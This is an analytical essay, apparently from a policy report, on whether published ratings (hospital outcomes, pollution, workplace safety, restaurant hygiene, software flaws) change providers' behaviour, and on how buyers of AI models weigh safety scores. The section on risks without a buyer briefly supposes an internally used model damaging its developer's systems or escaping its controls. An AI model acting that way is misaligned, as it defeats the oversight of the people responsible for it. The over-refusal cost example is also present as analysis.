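Individual studies may get attention because their results are striking, so reviews that search for all the evidence are a useful check. Cochrane's *Impact of public release of performance data* (2018) includes research published up to June 2017. Only 12 studies met its standards, four of them cluster-randomised trials. Eight of the 12 took place in the United States.

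The reviewers concluded that publication may make little or no difference to which services patients choose, providers' decisions or their overall performance. The conclusion about performance depended on one study of 82 providers. Five studies suggested that some patient outcomes may improve slightly. The reviewers rated all this evidence as low certainty, meaning better studies could easily change the conclusions. They could not combine the studies into one estimate because the settings and measures differed too much.

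The Cochrane review found no evidence about adverse effects because none of its 12 studies answered the question. That is no reason to worry less about the patients turned away in New York or the follow-up appointments cancelled in England. One study in the review suggests that publication may benefit disadvantaged groups less, but these are groups of patients rather than low-scoring hospitals.

Its main findings concern providers in general and give no separate estimate for low performers. A small average effect is equally compatible with the results in New York, where the few flagged hospitals improved and the good ones hardly changed, and in Cleveland, where the worst hospitals did no better than the others. If a tenth of hospitals cut their mortality by 1.2 points and the rest did not change, the average would fall by only 0.12 points, which would have been hard to detect in most of these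 studies. To distinguish the two patterns, reviewers would need each study's results for low performers and a comparison group that started equally low.

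## Before-and-after studies of companies rated on pollution, workplace safety, hygiene and software flaws

Most AI developers are for-profit companies, so they resemble ordinary companies more closely than hospitals and schools, which are mostly public or non-profit. Researchers have followed factories, employers, restaurants and software vendors after someone publicly rated or named them. Some of these companies also harm people who aren't their customers, such as a factory's neighbours.

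### Environmental ratings for investors

In the early 1990s, the rating agency KLD Research & Analytics began rating companies on their social and environmental conduct. Its ratings help investors choose responsible companies. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) predicted that poorly rated firms would respond most, especially if they could improve cheaply or expected to gain more from improving. A poor rating should therefore have more effect in industries where cleaner equipment is cheaper.

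According to Chicago Booth, one study found that poorly rated firms tended to reduce their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or no rating, which seems to confirm the study's main prediction.

The comparison with well-rated firms is weak evidence because regression to the mean would also make poorly rated firms improve and well-rated firms decline. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study in which firms with favourable early KLD ratings went on to perform worse. The researchers concluded that the good ratings caused the decline, and a company that has already earned praise may well put its effort elsewhere. If ratings do cause both changes, they could help the weakest firms without raising the average.

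Unrated firms are a better comparison group, provided they initially polluted as heavily as the poorly rated ones. But poor ratings partly reflected lasting differences between firms. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that the environmental "concerns" KLD listed summarized a company's past performance fairly well, and that firms with more concerns also had slightly more pollution and more violations in later years. The difference could be small either because the bad firms improved or because they had been rated after an unusually bad year. KLD's list of environmental "strengths" did not accurately predict pollution or violations.

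### Indonesia's coloured factories

Indonesia's government launched a rating programme called PROPER in June 1995. It gave each factory one of five colours: gold for excellent, green for very good, blue for adequate, red for breaking environmental standards and black for the worst polluters. According to the Union of International Associations, the government at first withheld the factories' names and announced only that 115 were red and six were black.

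García López, Sterner and Afsah, in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, compared participating factories with a control group. They measured the concentration of pollutants that can kill fish by using up the oxygen in water. Participating factories reduced it immediately and continued to do so in the following months, by about 32% in total. Factories with poor compliance records responded most strongly.

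Grades changed mainly at the boundary between red and blue. *Indonesia's program for pollution control, evaluation, and rating (PROPER)* reports that the programme had a significant effect in moving factories from breaking the rules to complying with them, which means from red or black to at least blue. This doesn't show that factories already complying went on to earn green or gold.

This result is encouraging for a publisher that cares most about the lowest scorers, but it has two weaknesses. The control group rules out regression to the mean only if its factories started out equally dirty. The study also measured concentration, in milligrams per litre, so a factory that discharged the same amount of pollution in 47% more water would show the same 32% reduction. Heavy dilution by many factories seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, but total pollution would have been harder to game.

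The early secrecy also makes it harder to tell why the factories improved. Any cuts they made before the government named them can't have been a response to public anger, but they may have learned something from their ratings or feared that the government would name them later. The programme collapsed in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis, so its first version lasted only about three years.

### Publicity that changes firms nobody named

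Ratings may also affect unrated companies. Sharkey and Bromley studied how a firm's pollution changed as more of its peers received ratings, using KLD's ratings and the emissions data that manufacturers must report to the US government. Chicago Booth reports that rated firms cut their emissions further when their peers also had ratings, and that rated peers could influence even firms without a rating.

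If ratings also led unrated firms to pollute less, Chatterji and Toffel's comparison of rated and unrated firms would understate the effect of the ratings.

Press releases about dangerous workplaces allow a stronger test of this kind of influence. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines employers that break safety rules, began issuing press releases about violators in 2009. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, OSHA had to issue a release whenever a fine was at least $40,000, and it sent the releases to local media and industry trade publications.

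*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to estimate the effect of publicity. An employer with a $41,000 fine has probably behaved about as badly as one with a $39,000 fine, but the rule required a press release only for the first. If other workplaces near the first employer then improve more than those near the second, publicity is the likely reason. Regression to the mean should affect both groups equally.

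Johnson found that publicising one facility's violations led other facilities to comply substantially better and to have fewer injuries. He estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. A press release can reach many employers while an inspection deals with one, so the estimate doesn't mean that a release has 210 times the effect at any one workplace.

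Johnson distinguishes "specific deterrence", which changes the behaviour of the company named in a press release, from "general deterrence", which changes the behaviour of other companies that want to avoid one. His main result concerns general deterrence. Safety+Health attributes the same improvement to the offending employer, but in his abstract Johnson claims it only for other facilities. The study is therefore strong evidence that publicity can change an industry, but much weaker evidence that a bad performer improves after a regulator names it.

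General deterrence could still lead weaker AI developers to improve, including those that no scorecard has graded yet, but only if they believe they could be graded next. An employer that commits serious violations knows that OSHA may inspect it and issue a press release, whereas a small AI developer may reasonably expect the Future of Life Institute to keep grading the same few large companies.

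Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly responses from their workers. According to the American Economic Association's summary, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect, though Johnson thinks social media might take over some of the newspapers' role. AI researchers are in demand and can easily change jobs, so a developer may also fear its staff's reaction. However, AI employees may care less about a poor safety grade, because it usually concerns dangers to other people, whereas OSHA's press releases concerned dangers to the workers themselves.

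### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness.

The grades seem to have influenced where people ate. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary of Jin and Leslie's estimates, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For a restaurant with annual sales of $1 million, the difference between a C and an A would be about $67,000 a year. This is some of the clearest evidence that the selection channel can work, at least when the grade is on the door and the customer is the person who might get sick.

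The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% when the programme began to 83% in 2003. Many restaurants must have improved their grades, unless many bad ones closed or inspectors became more lenient. These figures don't show whether the C restaurants improved or whether most of the new A grades went to restaurants that had only narrowly missed an A before.

The most influential finding was that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% after Los Angeles began grading restaurants. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates it identified. *Full Disclosure*, by Fung, Graham and Weil, also used Los Angeles as its model of successful disclosure.

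Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. In 1998, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state. Ho and colleagues reproduced the result from the same data. They also collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and reports of salmonella cases going back to 1964, and found another explanation for the difference.

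Shortly before the grades began, southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. The main cause seems to have been contamination at one large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter procedures, and salmonella declined across the region. The table shows reported cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

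| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Northern California had no such outbreak and so no similar decline. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the whole state, so they credited restaurant grades with a decline that also occurred in southern counties without grades. Ho and colleagues checked this by running the original model as if those other counties had adopted grades in 1998. It estimated effects statistically indistinguishable from the effect in Los Angeles, although none of the counties had changed its policy.

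The original model also contained an error. Jin and Leslie used digestive disorders that don't come from food as a second comparison, to allow for general changes in hospital admissions. The effect of grading should then be

The estimate is the change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles minus the change in the comparison region, minus the same difference for other digestive admissions.

With the rest of Southern California as the comparison region, and changes measured in logarithms, Ho and colleagues' figures give

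(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01,

which is close to no effect at all. But the original model assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend in the comparison region. It replaced the −0.19 and the 0.09 with a single average of −0.05, which produced an apparent effect of about −0.28, or 24% fewer admissions.

Correcting this error still left a significant 18% reduction in cities that required restaurants to post their grades, with the rest of California as the comparison region. The estimate shrank to about 10%, and was no longer significant, when Ho and colleagues also counted campylobacter, another leading cause of foodborne illness. Salmonella then made up a smaller share of the data, so the outbreak had less influence on the estimate.

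Jin and Leslie (2019) reply that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state, though the decline they report is pronounced compared with central and northern California and insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. For the grades to explain this, they would have had to reduce illness in the neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question whether one county's grades could have had such a large effect on the whole region so quickly. Some people do eat in the next county, but salmonella fell by 41% in Orange County in 1998 and by only 20% in Los Angeles, so the egg outbreak is a much better explanation for the regional decline.

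The grades may still have affected health. In the corrected comparison with the rest of Southern California, the 95% confidence interval for required posting runs from roughly 18% fewer admissions to 22% more. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, few enough that an outbreak can easily hide a moderate benefit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their improved designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

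A later study of New York City was more favourable. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that after the city introduced letter grades, salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. But this study also compares one city with the rest of its state, so a regional outbreak or a change in the food supply could distort the result in the same way.

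Ho and colleagues offer no evidence against the findings on inspection scores and revenue, which they did not re-examine. The grades may therefore have raised hygiene scores and attracted customers without detectably reducing illness. An AI scorecard could likewise improve developers' grades and affect their sales without anyone being able to tell whether their models do less harm.

The dispute also affects a piece of evidence for unravelling. In cities that had not yet made posting compulsory, restaurants could choose whether to display their cards. Jin and Leslie estimated that illness fell about as much there as in cities with compulsory posting, as we would expect if customers treated a missing card as a bad sign. But most large cities made posting compulsory within a year, so the "voluntary" estimate mostly reflects 1998 and the "compulsory" one mostly 1999, and illness was falling in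 both years anyway. Jin and Leslie themselves advised caution about the comparison.

### Software flaws and the speed of patches

Of these companies, software vendors are the most similar to AI developers. When someone finds a security flaw in a program, the vendor can fix it with a small update called a patch. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) describes timely patches as a key part of more secure software. A researcher who finds a flaw can report it privately or publish it, and many people in the industry believe that publication makes vendors release patches faster.

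An earlier version of their study supports that belief. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined data from the security website SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, which passes reports of flaws to vendors. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

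A vendor can learn about a flaw from either a private or a public report, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of publicity. But nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. Researchers might be more likely to publish flaws that are easy to fix, which would exaggerate the effect of disclosure, or flaws that the vendor has already ignored, which would hide it.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted how long flaws in the study's data went unpatched and presented the result as a challenge to the popular belief. A simple plot doesn't adjust for differences between the flaws, and the study found that vendors patched severe flaws faster and flaws that CERT/CC had not handled more slowly. Arora and colleagues' estimate is probably more reliable than the plot, but its accuracy depends on how well they adjusted for those differences.

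Even if the estimate is right, publishing a software flaw puts more pressure on a vendor than publishing a safety score, because attackers can use the flaw to harm the vendor's customers and the danger grows each day it goes unpatched. An attacker can't learn from a 60% refusal rate which request will succeed. Publishing a flaw is more like publishing a working jailbreak than a scorecard, and the jailbreak could also do harm before the developer fixed it.

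The estimates describe vendors in general, so they don't show whether habitually slow vendors responded more than fast ones. Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, but this difference may have nothing to do with how strongly they responded to disclosure.

### What stood behind the ratings

Different people could act on the information in each case, and they had different powers over the company.

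| What became public | Who could put pressure on the company | Evidence about the worst performers |
|---|---|---|
| KLD's environmental ratings | Investors | Cut toxic emissions more than other firms |
| Indonesia's factory colours | Local communities and perhaps the environmental regulator | Responded most |
| OSHA's press releases | The regulator and workers | Other firms improved, with less evidence about the named ones |
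| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Customers and health inspectors | More A grades, but no separate result for C restaurants |
| Software flaws | Customers, with attackers adding urgency | No separate result for slow vendors |

Accounts conflict on the regulator's role in Indonesia. Garcia, Afsah and Sterner (2008), in *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs*, write that PROPER had no deterrents or incentives except those that followed from disclosure. Development Asia's *Reducing Upstream Waste through Public Disclosure*, however, describes legal enforcement as well as public pressure for factories rated blue, red or black. The programme collapsed and later resumed, so the two may partly describe different periods. In either case, a red rating meant that the government believed a factory was breaking environmental standards, so its managers could reasonably have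 worried about prosecution even if nobody threatened it.

Johnson's study separates the effect of publicity from that of punishment more cleanly, because employers just above and just below the cutoff paid nearly the same fine. Publicity therefore had an effect beyond that of the fine. But it came from OSHA, which could also inspect and fine other employers. A nearby employer that read about a $41,000 fine learned that inspectors were active in the area, and may have improved partly to avoid a fine of its own. Johnson's evidence about workers makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but a press release from a private group with no inspectors might still have had less effect.

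KLD is the closest match to the institutes that grade AI companies, since it could not fine companies or shut them down. The firms it rated poorly still seem to have improved more than others, although that comparison is one of the most exposed to regression to the mean. The spam experiment is stronger evidence that publicity can work without a regulator, because the researchers chose at random which organisations to expose.

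The role of customers was clearest in Los Angeles, where a dirty kitchen endangered the people paying for the meal. Neighbours of an Indonesian factory could complain about pollution in the river without being customers. People harmed by an AI model may be scattered across many countries and may not know which model was involved, so they would find it harder than either group to put pressure on the developer.

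## How the buyers of AI models differ from patients

Publishing scores moves business to higher-scoring suppliers only if buyers see the scores and act on them, and few hospital patients do either. Buyers of AI models can often switch suppliers more easily than patients can switch hospitals, but they usually have less to lose from an unsafe product.

### How patients choose a hospital

In an American poll from April 2015, only about one person in five had seen specific cost or quality information about a hospital, insurer or doctor, according to KFF Health News' *Few Consumers Are Using Quality, Price Information To Make Health Decisions*. About 6% had ever used quality information to choose one. *Americans' growing exposure to clinician quality information* found that awareness of such information was higher in 2014 and 2015 than in 2010.

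Even patients with time to plan make little use of ratings. *Public reporting of hospital quality* cites a survey of heart bypass patients in Pennsylvania, in which 2% said published death rates had affected their decision. In another survey eight years later, 11% of patients had looked for information about hospitals before major elective surgery. Most patients in both surveys said they were interested in such information, but published reports can be hard to find, interpret or trust.

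Ratings can still influence the few people who read them. *Comparison of hospital rating websites among each other* cites a German survey of 812 people about choosing a hospital for major urological cancer surgery. Only 4.3% had used a rating website, but almost 30% of those said it had changed their choice. That is about ten people, or just over 1% of everyone surveyed.

Many patients have little time or freedom to choose. *Hospital choice in Germany from the patient's perspective* (de Cruppé and Geraedts, 2017) surveyed 1,925 hospital patients and found that 63% had picked the hospital themselves. Ambulance crews and doctors had decided for most of the others. More than half of the patients were admitted within a day of learning that they needed to be in hospital. Of those who chose for themselves, 59% relied on an earlier stay at the same hospital, and fewer than 4% considered its record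 of success with their type of treatment.

Urgency changes which hospital people want. *The effect of public reporting of acute myocardial infarction* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that told 494 South Koreans about the official hospital ratings and asked where they would go. For a heart attack, 58% chose the nearest hospital and 20% a well-rated one. For cancer, 17% chose the nearest and 28% a well-rated one. The respondents were mostly young city-dwellers who had received the survey from friends, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole country. Heart attack patients can have good reason to ignore ratings, because they may arrive too late if they travel further for a better hospital.

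Doctors could use the ratings on their patients' behalf, but they seldom do. Ferrua, Sicotte and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative Quality Indicators for Hospital Choice*, surveyed 503 French family doctors about three public sources of hospital ratings. For each source, 84% to 89% of the doctors said they never used it to guide a patient, while 92% said they often or always relied on their own experience. In Denmark, *Which factors decided general practitioners' choice of hospital* found that family doctors often chose the hospital for the patient, usually because it was close.

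Insurance further limits patients' choice. According to Healthcare Economist's *Why Hasn't Public Value Reporting Led to More Patients Choosing High Value Care?* (2018), many Americans are influenced more by their insurer's network, or by friends and relatives, than by information about quality. *Challenging selective contracting* explains that Swiss patients who go to a hospital outside their home canton may be covered only up to the home canton's maximum.

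*Do patients' preferences prevail in hospital selection* (Salampessy, Ikkersheim and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,740 Dutch patients' choices between hypothetical hospitals with insurance records of where the same people had gone for breast cancer or cataract surgery. Quality mattered most in the hypothetical choices. In the real ones, travel distance accounted for 85.5% of the statistical model's explanatory power for breast cancer and 95.5% for cataracts, although all four hospitals were in the same metropolitan area. The records didn't show who had recommended each hospital, so some of the apparent effect of distance may come from doctors referring patients to the nearest one.

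Other studies find that quality has some effect on where patients go. *The impact of quality on hospital choice* cites research on English hip patients, who would travel 0.9 kilometres further, or 6% of the average distance, for a hospital whose patients reported clearly better results. Death rates made no significant difference to their choice. *What is a star worth to Medicare beneficiaries* cites a study in which a change in an American hospital's magazine ranking changed its number of non-emergency patients by about 5%, and New York's worst heart-surgery hospitals lost a tenth of their bypass patients after the state flagged them. Presentation also matters. In a randomised trial described in *Impact of an educational program and decision tool*, pregnant women who received easier-to-read data were more likely to pick a hospital with a low caesarean rate, but they were just as likely to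 have a caesarean.

### Four kinds of AI buyer

Chatbot users pay a monthly fee or nothing, and they judge a chatbot mainly by its answers. Caoui (2025) analysed comparisons in which users saw two models' responses and picked the better one. Users tended to prefer models that did well on capability benchmarks, and their tastes differed mostly over style, such as tone, length and formatting. They could see those qualities in the responses, but they couldn't see how either model would answer someone who wanted help poisoning a person.

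App developers usually pay for AI models by the amount of text processed. Many buy access through OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one connection. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases there and on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and found that programming apps used models close to the most capable available, while translation and role-play apps mostly used much less capable ones.

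Software can even choose a model separately for each request. *HyDRA* (2026) describes a program that estimates how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use a request needs, then sends it to the cheapest model that is good enough at all four. On one coding benchmark, it nearly matched the results of always using a strong model and cost 54% less. Safety isn't one of the four criteria, so a better safety score would not bring an AI developer more requests from this program. Adding a safety requirement might not be hard, because the program reads each model's abilities from a file that its operator can edit.

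In a company with a procurement office, the employees who want a model, the lawyers and security staff who review it, and the manager who signs the contract may be different people. They have good reason to look closely at risks to the company itself, such as data leaks. Their choice may also depend on which cloud company they already use. In the period Demirer and colleagues studied, Amazon's and Google's clouds sold Anthropic's models, while Microsoft's sold OpenAI's and added Anthropic's only later. A company tied to one cloud was like a patient limited to an insurer's network.

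A government department may buy in much the same way as a company, but with taxpayers' money and under public tender rules. It also answers to many of the people whom an unsafe model could harm, so it has more reason than a company to pay for their protection. An official with a fixed budget may still see little reason to pay, because preventing fraud against the public doesn't save the department money.

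### Patients and AI buyers compared

The table describes typical cases, and there are exceptions to every row.

| | Patient choosing a hospital | Buyer choosing an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly an insurer or the state | The buyer, though some chatbots and downloads are free |
| Who suffers from poor safety | Mostly the patient | Sometimes the buyer, often strangers |
| Who advises | Doctors and relatives | Colleagues, cloud companies, popularity rankings or the buyer's own experts |
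| How often the buyer chooses | Rarely, and sometimes within hours | Anywhere from every request to once per contract |
| Cost of switching | Travel, new doctors, perhaps lost insurance cover | Anywhere from a changed setting to months of testing |
| Number of suppliers | A few within reach | Dozens |
| Multihoming (using several suppliers at once) | Rarely practical for one treatment | Common |

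Price matters more to AI buyers than to patients because AI buyers pay for the models themselves. In Germany, a patient's choice of hospital hardly affects what the insurer pays, so the patient has no financial reason to accept a worse hospital. AI buyers often have a financial reason to accept a worse model, since Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar capability scores. Open-weight models also had the worst results on Gray Swan's safety tests. Yet open models consistently handled less than 30% of the text processed on OpenRouter, so many buyers were paying more for closed models. They may have done so for reliability, familiarity or safety, but the market shares alone don't show which.

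AI buyers learn more from experience than patients do, because someone who uses a model every day soon discovers whether it is slow or inaccurate. But they learn little about rare dangers this way. If a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 requests, a person who makes 20 requests a day has only about a 7% chance of encountering this in a year, and might not notice if the harm fell on someone else. Even an experienced user could therefore learn something new from a published safety score.

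Buyers of AI models have much more choice than patients. The Dutch researchers compared four hospitals, while OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Having more suppliers should make it easier for a buyer to leave a low scorer, but it also makes it harder for a scorecard to cover the market. A buyer who leaves one of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades might move to a developer that nobody has graded.

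AI models also change faster than hospitals do. According to Demirer and colleagues, none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. New York's hospital reports used old data but still described hospitals that patients could choose. A model's safety score might be useless after a year because few people would still be buying it. A score for the developer's general practices should stay useful for longer.

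Multihoming, or using more than one supplier, should make switching easier, since the buyer has already done some of the technical and legal work. Fradkin (2025) found that it was common among apps. Demirer and colleagues later found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still concentrated over 90% of their use on a single model, so they may have been trying out the others without depending on them.

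Multihoming, where a buyer uses models from several developers, could also protect a weaker developer. A bank might use a high-scoring model to talk to customers and a cheap, low-scoring one to summarise internal documents. This could be a reasonable way for the bank to manage its own risk, but the weaker developer would keep some business that it might otherwise have lost and had to improve to win back.

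### Who bears the harm

The most important difference between patients and AI buyers is that patients usually bear most of the harm from a bad choice. A patient who chooses a bad hospital may die there, though some of the harm reaches other people, as when a patient brings an infection home. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI model is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the buyer and the seller, such as fraud victims.

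Suppose a company is choosing between two equally capable models. The standard model has a 1% chance each year of an incident that does $100 million of damage, so the expected harm is $1 million. The safer model reduces the chance to 0.4% and the expected harm to $400,000, but costs $50,000 more because its developer spends more on safeguards. The company would bear 2% of any damage, and strangers would bear the rest.

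| Yearly cost | Standard model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected harm to everyone | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Part of that harm borne by the buyer | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Price plus the buyer's part of the harm | $120,000 | $158,000 |
| Price plus all of the harm | $1,100,000 | $550,000 |

The safer model would halve the total cost but leave the buyer $38,000 worse off, because the buyer would pay an extra $50,000 and save only $12,000 from the $600,000 reduction in harm. A buyer that considers only its own costs will therefore choose the standard model, even if a scorecard reports both risks perfectly. If it bore 90% of the harm, as a patient might, the reduction would be worth $540,000 to it, and it would choose the safer model. In this example, the buyer has to bear at least 8.3% of the harm before the safer model is worth the extra price.

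The weaker developer would have little reason to improve. Even if both models cost the same, it could win this buyer with a discount of slightly more than $12,000. Giving 1,000 such customers that discount would cost about $12 million a year, while matching its rival's safety would cost $20 million a year and prevent $600 million of expected harm.

The 2% is only an illustration, and the buyer's real share is much larger for some dangers, such as deleted files, than for others. Court judgments against the buyer or a scandal that drives away its customers could raise that share. Some buyers also care about strangers for moral reasons. Safety scores should therefore influence buyers most when they measure dangers to the buyer, so a single overall grade could hide the scores that buyers would act on.

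### When safety makes a product less attractive

In that example, the buyer would have chosen the safer model if it had cost no more. But some safeguards make a model less useful, and a buyer might reject a model with those safeguards even at the same price.

Suppose a company's staff and customers send a model 10,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A safeguard blocks 18 of the harmful ones but also wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100. If each wrong refusal wastes $2 of someone's time, the safeguard costs the company $200. If each harmful request would have done $100 of damage, the safeguard prevents $1,800 of damage, of which the company would have borne 2%, or $36. Counting everyone affected, the safeguard saves $1,600, but the company loses $164 by using it.

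Buyers who want a permissive model will dislike the safeguard even more. A low safety score could attract them, whereas patients don't look for a hospital with a high death rate.

Delay has a similar effect. A developer may slow a model down by having a second model check each answer before the user sees it, or by requiring a person to approve an agent's actions. When several companies host the same model, OpenRouter can choose a host for each request based on speed or price. A host that added a slow safety check could lose business automatically, even if no buyer decided that safety was unimportant.

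Better engineering can reduce these conflicts, for instance by making wrong refusals rarer. Buyers may also reward refusals much less readily than they reward safety work that makes a product more useful, such as training an email agent to ignore hidden instructions.

### Risks without a buyer

Some dangers arise when a model has no buyers. An AI developer may use a new model internally for months before selling it, to write software or do research. During that time, the model could damage the company's systems or escape its controls, or an employee could misuse it. Customers can't respond by refusing to buy the model, because it isn't for sale yet. They could boycott the developer's other products, but only if they knew about the internal model. Hospitals have no close equivalent, because they can hardly provide dangerous care without patients.

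When users of a free, downloadable model switch to a safer one, the developer loses no sales, though it might lose prestige or customers for its other services. Companies that host the model for a fee would lose revenue, but they can replace it with another developer's model. Demirer and colleagues found that more than 20 companies hosted some of the open models.

Downloaded copies of a model stay in use after the developer improves the next version. Other people can modify them, and some may remove the safeguards. A published score may then be accurate for the original model but a poor guide to the version that does the harm.

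Theft creates a similar problem, because criminals who steal a model's parameters can run it without paying, and the developer can't stop them by closing their accounts. Buyers might reward a developer for good security if they worried about losing their own data in the same break-in, but they would have less reason to pay for protecting the model itself.

In all these cases, pressure has to come from people other than the model's users, such as employees, investors, insurers or regulators. These people could still learn from published safety metrics, so the reputation channel may work even where the selection channel can't.

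### Why companies may be better buyers than patients

Corporate buyers have several advantages over patients. A large company can employ people who understand safety tests. It can also test a model on its own tasks before signing a contract, whereas a patient can't try out several surgeons before choosing one. If a published score looks doubtful, the company can ask the developer for the underlying evidence.

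Health care offers some evidence that professional purchasers use quality data more than patients do. According to *Public reporting of hospital quality*, health insurers in New York appeared to contract more often with high-quality heart surgeons and to avoid those with unusually poor results. But expertise doesn't guarantee that buyers will use the data. Most of the French family doctors never used the ratings, although they knew far more about medicine than their patients did. Over half of the same doctors thought that such indicators improve care, so a general dislike of measurement doesn't explain why the ratings went unused. A company's procurement staff could likewise approve of safety scorecards and keep buying from the supplier they know.

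Companies can also write safety requirements into their contracts. A buyer could require the developer to pass a named test before each update, report serious incidents within three days and pay compensation if a safeguard fails. This gives the developer something definite to lose, whereas a public grade may not affect its income. Compensation would also make the developer pay for more of the harm. However, buyers will probably bargain hardest for protection against their own losses. In the example above, a clause that saved strangers $600,000 would be worth only $12,000 to the buyer unless those strangers could sue the buyer.

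One demanding customer can protect other people. If a bank insists on stronger defences against fraud and the developer builds them into the model that everyone uses, smaller customers and the public benefit without negotiating. The developer might instead give the bank a special version and leave the general model unchanged, though this is less likely if maintaining two versions is expensive.

A company can often make a more believable threat to leave than a patient can. A software company that buys through a marketplace may be able to switch models in an afternoon, though a bank that has built a model into its fraud checks might need months to test a replacement. A single large customer can also be worth more to a developer than thousands of individual subscribers. A weaker developer that wanted such a customer would have a strong reason to improve if the customer asked about safety before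 signing.

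## Whether buyers of AI models act on safety information

Buyers of AI models switch quickly when a better or cheaper model comes out, but there is little evidence that a published safety score has ever made them switch. In the closest case, some people changed chatbots during a dispute over military use in early 2026, but far more kept the one they had.

### What buyers say they want

Research on companies' use of AI has relied almost entirely on surveys, according to Demirer and colleagues. They cite three surveys of demand for particular models, from the software company Kong and the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures. All three companies do business in the AI market, which could bias their findings about what buyers want.

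"Security" is an especially ambiguous answer in a survey of AI buyers. A bank that ranks it first may mean only that the developer must not leak or keep the bank's own data. A developer with an F on the AI Safety Index could meet that demand by promising to delete customers' prompts, even if its model still helped fraudsters. To learn whether safety scores matter to buyers, researchers would have to ask separately about the buyer's data and about harm to other people.

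Sellers also make claims about what their customers want. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told *Fortune* that companies want models that are easy to control and understand. He may be right, but a company can want a model that follows instructions because it is more useful, without caring what the same model does for someone else.

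A choice experiment estimates the monetary value of such preferences. People choose repeatedly between hypothetical products, and researchers calculate the discount that would compensate for a missing feature. If people are as likely to pick an uncertified chatbot at $17 a month as a certified one at $20, the certificate is worth $3 a month to them. But participants don't have to pay the $3, so the estimate could be too high. The Dutch patients similarly gave quality more weight in hypothetical choices of hospital than in real ones.

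Caoui's comparisons used real models, but people didn't pay for the models there either. Caoui estimates that the value of language models to each user rose by $37 to $53 a month between 2024 and 2025, and attributes 61% of the average user's gain to more intelligent models. Because the comparisons were blind, people could not have considered a developer's safety score.

A more useful experiment would show safety scores to a random half of the buyers in a real marketplace and record what they bought. OpenRouter would suit this experiment. Demirer and colleagues describe its usage rankings as influential, and the model-page features they list include price, speed and data retention policies, but no safety score. Los Angeles restaurants, by contrast, displayed their grades in the window, where customers could easily see them.

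### How buyers switch

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of each new model jumped immediately and levelled off within a few weeks.

The new models did not necessarily take users from competitors. Claude 3.7 mostly replaced Claude 3.5, and neither Google model caused an obvious drop in the use of rival companies' models. A weaker developer could therefore keep most of its customers even while a safer competitor grew quickly.

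A researcher could use Fradkin's method to check whether use of low-scoring models fell after a safety result was published. Fradkin warns that the method assumes nothing else affected demand as much at the same time. This would be hard to ensure because developers release new models so often. For example, Anthropic's share of use on OpenRouter reached 50% in early 2025, after the release of Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and then Google overtook it with new models of its own.

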